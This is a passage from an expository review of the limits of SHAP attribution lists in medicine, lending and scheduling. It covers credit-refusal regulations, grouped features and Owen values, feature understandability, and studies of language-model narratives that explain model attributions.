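Practitioners sometimes find the features themselves hard to interpret. The ALS model records the caregiver's employment status as a number from 1 to 8, where 3 means unemployed and 5 means looking after home or family. In the researchers' example, this feature affected the prediction most, and its value was 5. A clinician has to look up what that number means, and she might assume that 5 is more of something than 3, although the order of the categories is arbitrary.

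The income data recorded education twice, as a category and as a number, so SHAP could split the credit between the two columns, as it did with the duplicated missed-payments column. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed the duplication.

A feature with a familiar name can still be hard to interpret. In the nurse-scheduling model, the most influential feature on average was a cumulative fatigue score, which combines penalties for consecutive shifts, overtime, night work, lack of recovery time and weekends. The penalty for consecutive shifts alone rises from about 25 points after three shifts to 45 after five. A nurse who sees a long bar for fatigue cannot tell which penalties produced it. Clearer wording and sensible groups can help, but someone has to decide how much detail to hide in each group.

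### Causes and mechanisms

Doctors reason about what is happening in a patient's body, while an attribution only measures a feature's effect on the model's output. Several of the heart specialists expected NT-proBNP to be the most important of the seven values. This substance rises in the blood when the heart is under strain, so it can help predict decompensation without being what needs treatment. The internist objected to the counterfactual table's suggestion of a lower NT-proBNP because doctors cannot influence it directly. A SHAP chart contains no such suggestion, but it also doesn't show whether a feature is a cause of the disease or only a marker of it.

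One cardiologist said they would use the SHAP chart when deciding on medication doses and would look into problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency. It seems reasonable to use the chart as a prompt to investigate, but not to choose a dose from the length of a bar. A low haemoglobin value, for example, might come from iron deficiency or from excess fluid diluting the blood, and the bar would be the same length in both cases even though they need different treatment.

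When a list gives no causal explanation, readers often supply their own. One participant in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues saw that the model associated being widowed with a higher income, and reasoned that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets. This may be true, but nothing in the chart supports it. The participant could probably have explained the opposite association equally well.

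### Normal ranges, trends and similar cases

A heart-failure nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Doctors use these ranges to compare a patient's laboratory value with what is normal in healthy people, while SHAP compares it with the background data, which may come entirely from sick people.

Suppose a normal result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is below 110, but the patients in the background data average 150. If the model is a weighted sum, creatinine gets an attribution of zero for a patient with a result of 150. The doctor sees an abnormal result with no bar next to it and may conclude that the model ignores kidney function. Printing the normal range on the chart would show that the result is abnormal, but the doctor would also need to know that the bars compare the patient with the background average.

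The baseline can be surprising. The heart-failure model was built from 173 sets of results, 95 of them from patients with decompensation. If the software used these data as its background, the chart would start from a risk of roughly 55%, much higher than a reader would expect for a typical patient at home.

Cardiologists also wanted to see changes over time. One said that a steep rise in a value can matter more than a single result. Another said they would learn little from a risk of 83%, but would call the patient immediately if the risk had increased tenfold. The model used only individual test results, so the developers would have had to build a different model, rather than redesign the chart, to show how a rising value affected the prediction.

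Antoniadi and colleagues summarise 2019 interviews in which Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians what they need from explanations. The clinicians wanted to check a model's output against their own medical knowledge and to know when the model might fall short. An attribution list doesn't show how often the model was right in similar cases. Some clinicians suggested showing similar patients and what their doctors had done for them. Fraud analysts also need context beyond the listed features before they clear a customer.

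### What to do next

The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed said that seeing the important features drew their attention to particular aspects of a patient and helped them decide how to proceed. Only two of the eight ALS professionals agreed that their system did this, perhaps partly because the features gave them little new to act on. Nobody can change a patient's age at onset or a caregiver's former job. Breathlessness may be treatable, but the clinic already assessed it at each visit.

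At the hospital in Taiwan, 100 of the 156 nurses said that SHAP explanations had shown them ways to improve their scheduling priority. Recent overtime, which a nurse may have some control over, was among the model's most influential features, but years of experience, which she can't change in the short term, ranked even higher. The survey didn't record whether nurses acted on what they learned or got better shifts as a result.

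A list that includes things people can change still doesn't show which change would work, how much it would cost or whether it would be safe. An explicit what-if table doesn't show this either, unless someone checks it first. The cardiologists objected to one counterfactual because its sodium value would be "incompatible with life". One cardiologist warned that another counterfactual might prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion. A useful recommendation needs medical knowledge that neither kind of explanation contains.

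### What readers need to know already

An attribution list describes a model, so a reader also needs to know something about the subject to tell whether the model is wrong. Suppose a chart for a model that estimates income shows a large positive attribution for being 38. Someone who knows that incomes usually change gradually with age will suspect an error in the data. Without that knowledge, a reader can learn only that this model raises its estimate at 38. Listing more features or calculating the attributions more accurately wouldn't tell that reader whether the jump is real.

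The errors that people did catch fit this argument. One participant in the 2020 survey asked what was going on with the 37- and 38-year-olds, and the developer who found the strange blood pressures knew what a living patient's blood pressure can be. Experiments that rename features F1 to F5 or invent aliens as a precaution also remove the knowledge people need to spot a model's mistakes, so their results may underestimate how well experts can use a list to find errors.

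Few readers know both the subject and the method. The data scientists understood machine learning but may have known little about the economics of income. The cardiologists knew what NT-proBNP was, but some did not know what a SHAP value was. Some of the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed asked a specialist when part of an explanation was unclear.

People who know the subject can use their knowledge to invent reasons to believe the model instead of questioning it, as in the example of the widowed people and their inheritances.

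### When a list matches experience

Ten of the 15 heart specialists said the SHAP chart agreed with their own experience. Developers often treat such comments as evidence that a model is sound. This evidence is weaker the more often experts would say the same about a flawed model.

In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 100 are sound and 100 are flawed. Doctors say the explanations match their experience for 90 of the sound models and 80 of the flawed ones. A match then raises the chance that a model is sound only from 50% to 53% (90 out of 170). If the doctors found a match for only 20 of the flawed models, a match would raise the chance to 82% (90 out of 110).

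The heart-failure interviews don't measure how often doctors would accept a flawed model's explanation, because everyone saw the same prediction from the same model. Two experienced cardiologists had also checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand, so agreement was likely. A well-known marker such as NT-proBNP could easily rank first in a poor model as well as a good one, and a doctor who recognises it may not notice that the model treats potassium strangely.

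The scrambled charts in the 2020 survey come closer to a proper test, and participants found them about as reasonable as the correct ones. But those participants were data scientists looking at census data, and doctors looking at familiar laboratory values might well be harder to fool.

Medical researchers often check explanations against what people already believe. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Most of the rest compared them with the medical literature, and only 11% asked healthcare professionals. Comparing explanations with the literature can reveal an absurd model, but if flawed models would usually pass too, passing is weak evidence that a model is sound, just as it is when a doctor finds an explanation familiar.

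A mismatch can be more informative, because it may expose an error in the data, as the blood pressures below 20 did, or a real pattern that the expert didn't know about. The list alone can't show which it is, so someone has to investigate. If developers keep adjusting a model until nothing in its explanations surprises anyone, they may remove real discoveries along with the errors. They may also end up with explanations that experts see no reason to read. The internist, for example, said "I already knew that" when dismissing the two-value rule.

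Researchers could make doctors' agreement with an attribution list more meaningful by asking them to write down which features they expect to matter, and in which direction, before they see the list. They could then mix correct lists with scrambled ones and with lists from models with known faults. If the doctors accepted the faulty lists almost as often as the correct ones, their agreement would be no reason to trust the model.

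## Shorter, grouped and reworded lists

Users of attribution lists have asked for clearer wording, the combined effect of related features and some idea of what to do next. Developers can shorten a list, merge its rows, build the model from familiar features or have a language model turn the numbers into prose. People often prefer the result, but the evidence that they also understand the model better is much weaker. Each change can also remove or add information without the reader noticing.

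### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals in a few words long before SHAP existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

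This advice appears to be current. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes concern other matters. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists changes to claims of unintentional discrimination, the ban on discouraging applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

The commentary contains no evidence for the number four. It does explain how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. The reasons are then the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. An invented scorecard shows how the two methods can disagree:

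| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Card use | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 25 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost the most points on payment history (25). Compared with applicants who just passed, they lost more on card use (18) than on payment history (10). Choosing the comparison group is the same as choosing the baseline in SHAP. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, SHAP produces exactly these gaps if the lender uses the same group as its background data. The CFPB accepts both methods, but comparing with applicants who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them below the cut-off.

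A legally sufficient reason can give less information than one bar of a SHAP chart. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or explaining why the factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason just because its connection with credit looks strange, as in the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car.

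This is harder to satisfy with 120 features than with ten, because the four largest attributions may explain only part of the decision. The commentary doesn't discuss factors that matter only in combination, and its advice is about applicants, not staff who have to audit the model.

In Europe, the law puts more weight on how the lender used a person's data. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on judgment C-203/22, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that it could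 be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

A short SHAP list covers part of this, because it names the data and shows how far each item moved the estimate. A full list of 120 attributions would not be concise. Neither list would show the customer how different data would have changed the estimate, so a lender that follows the Court's suggestion has to run the model again with altered inputs. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right of access against the company's interests.

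### Adding related features together

Grouping can bring back some of what a short list omits. Twelve card balances with half a point each become a single row of +6, and no part of the total goes missing. The simplest method is to add up the attributions that SHAP has already calculated. Its weakness is that positive and negative contributions can cancel out, as they do for this invented applicant, whose estimated risk is 11% against a baseline of 12%:

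| Feature | Attribution | Group | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past three months | +11 | Payment record | +1 |
| Years without a missed payment before that | −10 | Payment record | +1 |
| Card balance now | +9 | Card balances | +1 |
| Card balance six months ago | −8 | Card balances | +1 |
| Yearly income | −3 | Income | −3 |

Income has the smallest attribution of the five features, but it comes first in the grouped list. That order is misleading for some groups and not for others. If the model mainly responds to changes in card debt, a high balance now raises the estimated risk and a high balance six months ago lowers it. Someone who has owed about the same amount all along then gets two long bars in opposite directions, although their card debt made little difference to the estimate. In that case, the total of +1 summarizes the effect of their card debt better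 than the two bars do.

For the payment record, however, a total of +1 hides that this applicant paid reliably for years and has recently stopped, which a loan officer would want to know. Software could avoid this by printing the positive and negative parts next to the total (+11 and −10), or by letting the officer expand the group.

The Owen value, also from game theory, takes the groups into account during the calculation. SHAP averages over every order in which the features could become known, including orders that split up a group. The Owen value averages only over the orders that keep each group's members together.

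The difference matters for duplicated features. In the earlier example, which averaged over similar people, a second copy of the missed-payment column raised debt from +22 to +26 and left each copy with +7 instead of the original +18. With the two copies in one group, only four orders remain:

| Order | Debt | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, first copy, second copy | +10 | +30 | 0 |
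| Debt, second copy, first copy | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| First copy, second copy, debt | +34 | +6 | 0 |
| Second copy, first copy, debt | +34 | 0 | +6 |
| **Average** | **+22** | **+9** | **+9** |

With Owen values, debt is back at +22, and the two copies of missed payments share the original 18 points. Adding up their ordinary SHAP values would have given missed payments only 14. The number of columns a lender uses to store one fact no longer affects how important the other facts look.

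If readers need only the group totals, the software can treat each group as a single feature, which also saves a lot of computation. Fifteen groups have 32,768 combinations of known and unknown groups, a tiny fraction of the number for 120 separate features.

However, whoever chooses the groups affects what readers see. A lender could hide an embarrassing feature, perhaps unintentionally, by grouping it with features whose contributions offset its own.

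The easiest groups to justify are the columns that software creates from a single fact. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) includes an explanation of why a model expects a customer to stay with a phone company. The customer's two-year contract counts in favour of staying, while a second column for the same contract, "not Month-to-month", counts against it. The second contribution is also odd, because the paper associates month-to-month contracts with customers who leave.

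Rossberg and colleagues expect that merging such columns would make explanations more accessible but less faithful to the model. The loss of faithfulness seems small for a customer, who can have only one type of contract, but larger for a developer who wants to know how the model handles each column.

Studies with people offer indirect evidence about grouping. Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when rules used new concepts, which suggests that readers may need time to learn what a group contains. A better test would be to show people grouped and ungrouped SHAP lists for the same predictions and ask them about cases where large contributions cancel out.

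### Building the model from features people understand

A clear group name doesn't help if the features themselves are obscure. Rossberg and colleagues try to address this before training the model. They ask people to rate every feature on the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire that covers how the feature is measured and how it relates to the outcome. In *Improving Explanations*, they pick the ten features most useful for prediction, then keep the five with the best ratings. For comparison, they also train a model on the five most useful features, whatever their ratings.

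They tried this on data about phone customers who might switch companies, and on body measurements used to predict whether someone smokes. In a second paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected new ratings and used the data to decide how many features passed the first step (nine for the phone data, eight for the smoking data). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each of the two possible outcomes.

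| Model | Phone data: most useful five | Phone data: understandable five | Smoking data: most useful five | Smoking data: understandable five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, first paper | 74.56% | 73.08% | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Random forest, first paper | 75.05% | 75.26% | 75.70% | 75.49% |
| Random forest, second paper | 75.35% | 75.25% | 75.40% | 75.54% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, and two of the six models with understandable features were slightly more accurate. In the second paper, the smoking model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, with no loss of accuracy.

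These figures compare five-feature models with each other, but Rossberg and colleagues also report results for random forests that used all the features. On the smoking data, which has 24 features, balanced accuracy averaged 83.1%, almost 8 points more than with either set of five. On the phone data it averaged 73.3%, so five features were enough. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned only the smaller models, but it suggests that limiting a model to five features can lower accuracy much more than choosing understandable features does, which lowers it very little.

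The first paper did not test the explanations on people. For the second, the researchers used a fixed template to turn SHAP values into sentences such as "their Monthly Charges of 96.05 are above average". Fifty-nine people rated explanations from both kinds of model on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was statistically significant.

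Another 60 people saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the one with understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data, clearly more than chance. People seem to notice the difference when they can compare directly. But they were judging how well they felt they understood, and nobody had to predict the model's output or find a mistake. People often overrate their understanding of SHAP charts, so this result can't replace such a test.

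In the first paper's ratings, people found "hearing (left)" the hardest feature in the smoking data, although it sounds simple. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what the recorded values meant. For some features, a short note on the units might therefore help people as much as replacing the feature would.

### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Templates produce stiff sentences, so developers increasingly use language models. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical system. The software sorts the features by absolute attribution, keeps the largest, and writes each as a name, a value and a contribution. It puts these into a prompt with a sentence about what the model predicts, and GPT-4o writes the narrative. For example, GPT-4o might turn a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07 into a statement that the living space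 raises the predicted price by about $16,400. A developer can add a few sample narratives to show the preferred style.

The language model has no access to the workings of the house-price model. It can restate the attributions, but anything it adds may be wrong.

Zytek and colleagues had a second GPT-4o program check the narratives against the attributions. Without any samples, every narrative from their basic prompt passed, but the texts were long and not in the style they wanted. With one hand-written sample, the pass rate fell to about 82%, and with three or five it was about 78%. Adding samples that the software had generated and checked itself may not have helped. The paper's overall table gives 95% for one hand-written sample plus one or three of these, but the separate results for the nine sets of narratives in those settings average about 80%.

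Much of the loss came from narratives about PDF files that might contain malware. None of these narratives passed. The samples used phrases such as "the large metadata size", and the language model copied this wording. Its prompt gave the size for only the file being described, so the model had no basis for calling it large. Some of these statements may well be true, but they are guesses. A developer could fix this by adding averages to the prompt.

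A language model can also learn from samples to draw conclusions that the attributions don't support. One sample in the *Explingo* collection, for a prediction about a schoolboy, includes the claim that male students "tend to be more likely to fail", which a single student's SHAP values don't show.

Automatic checks catch only some errors. The checking program agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 test narratives, but only after Zytek and colleagues had rewritten its instructions. Early versions regularly overlooked contributions described with the right number but the wrong direction. This would be a serious mistake in a lending office, where "income of £41,000 raised the risk" reads as fluently as "lowered the risk". The final version instead rejected some correct statements about poisonous mushrooms. The researchers suggest showing users the ordinary chart whenever a narrative fails the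 check.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) gives the language model more information, including the SHAP values, a picture of the chart, a plain description of each feature, the purpose of the model, and whether the reader is a specialist. The prompt also contains warnings, because in early trials ChatGPT sometimes confused the baseline with the prediction. In the lending example, this mistake would mean telling an applicant that the model predicted a risk of 12%, which is the baseline, instead of 31%.

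One of their examples describes a patient who, according to a model, is likely to have liver disease. The text explains that AST is a liver enzyme and that this patient's level is far above normal, which is the kind of context clinicians have found lacking in SHAP charts. But the text also says that a high value of another enzyme is "possibly due to alcohol use". SHAP values contain no information about the cause, and a doctor who reads the sentence might think the model had found evidence of drinking. The text isn't short either, since it goes through nine features one by one.

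Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate a SHAP chart alone, with a generic text and with a contextual text, on a scale from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average ratings were 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28. The doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they wanted shorter texts. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and their ratings don't show whether anyone would have noticed an error. The larger trial, in which a clinical interpretation made doctors more willing to accept advice, also didn't measure whether they were right to accept it.

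### Good narratives and poor decisions

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of narrative that scores well on quality also helps readers with a task. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers rather than people, and the same models had written the narratives. The narratives explained forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The forecasting model had nine features: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays.

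The readers did several tasks with and without narratives. In every comparison below, they had the SHAP values either way.

| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
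| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, but the other results don't rule out a modest benefit. On the second task, for instance, the result is consistent with anything from the narratives reducing the odds of a correct answer by a fifth to more than doubling them.

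To create the corrupted data, the researchers made past consumption implausibly low in winter and high in summer. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values faithfully and made the forecast sound sensible. Readers became more likely to call any forecast reliable, which was correct only for normal data. On an equal mix of normal and corrupted data, their overall accuracy would have fallen from 62.5% to about 57%. Similarly, a loan officer might be less inclined to check an income typed as £41,000 against a payslip showing £14,000 if a sentence explained how this good income lowered the risk.

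Lukassen and colleagues also used a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. Accuracy in estimating the error was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. They conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance, and in their first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence.

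It isn't clear how far these results apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text. But a language model can easily read a table of SHAP values, so prose that repeats the table adds little. A patient who can't read the chart might gain more from the prose. The result for corrupted data most needs testing with people, because an explanation that hides bad data could do real harm. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent text can't obscure the problem.

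### Other forms of explanation

Better wording doesn't add information that the attributions lack. For that, a developer has to change the kind of explanation. In the three-feature lending example, the applicant had a risk of 46%. If the lender rejects everyone above 40%, it could explain the rejection in any of these ways:

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attributions | High debt +22, missed payment +18, long job tenure −4 |
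| Rule | The model rejects anyone who has both high debt and a missed payment |
| Counterfactual | Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 6%, low enough for a loan |

The 6% is the model's output for the same applicant with no missed payment. SHAP's calculation used 16% for high debt and long job tenure, but that figure treats the missed payment as unknown, not absent. The counterfactual shows that high debt alone would not have led to a rejection, which no reader could work out from the attributions. But it leaves out that removing the debt would also have been enough to avoid rejection, with an estimate of 12%. The rule also covers other applicants, but not those who meet only half of it. Only the attributions account for the whole distance from the baseline. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, counterfactuals may have helped people overrule wrong predictions, but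 people found them harder to understand than SHAP charts.

Any of the three could appear as text or as a picture, and the format can affect how long people take. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared the two by asking participants to judge whether an AI was right to suggest a medical finding such as pneumonia. They took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the model, 42.8 with a written explanation, and 43.1 with both. Participants' opinions of an explanation's usefulness didn't always match how well they did with it, and this mismatch did not differ significantly between text and pictures. A saliency map has no named features, so the times may differ for SHAP charts.

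Some models can also explain their answers in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such explanations with attributions for three language models that answer questions about a passage. The attributions identified the sentences or words in the passage that most influenced an answer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how much each type of explanation of the original answer improved these predictions, averaged over the three models.

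| Explanation of the original answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word, in a fixed template | +8.6 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | +2.1 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | +3.5 |
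| Model's own step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +21.5 |

Rewriting the attributions in smoother language removed most of their value, perhaps because a concise paraphrase loses the passage's exact wording. Longer explanations sometimes helped. The gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points when the template had three sentences instead of one. A whole sentence was also far more informative than an isolated word. Similarly, a single column in a lender's data may mean little without the columns around it.

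Step-by-step reasoning did best, but not necessarily because it revealed how the model worked. Hong and Roth also gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the questions.

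This alternative isn't available for most of the models that SHAP explains. A lender's decision trees, for example, produce a number without any reasoning in words. A language model could write an explanation, but anything it adds beyond the attributions and the results of rerunning the trees is a guess about how they calculated the number.
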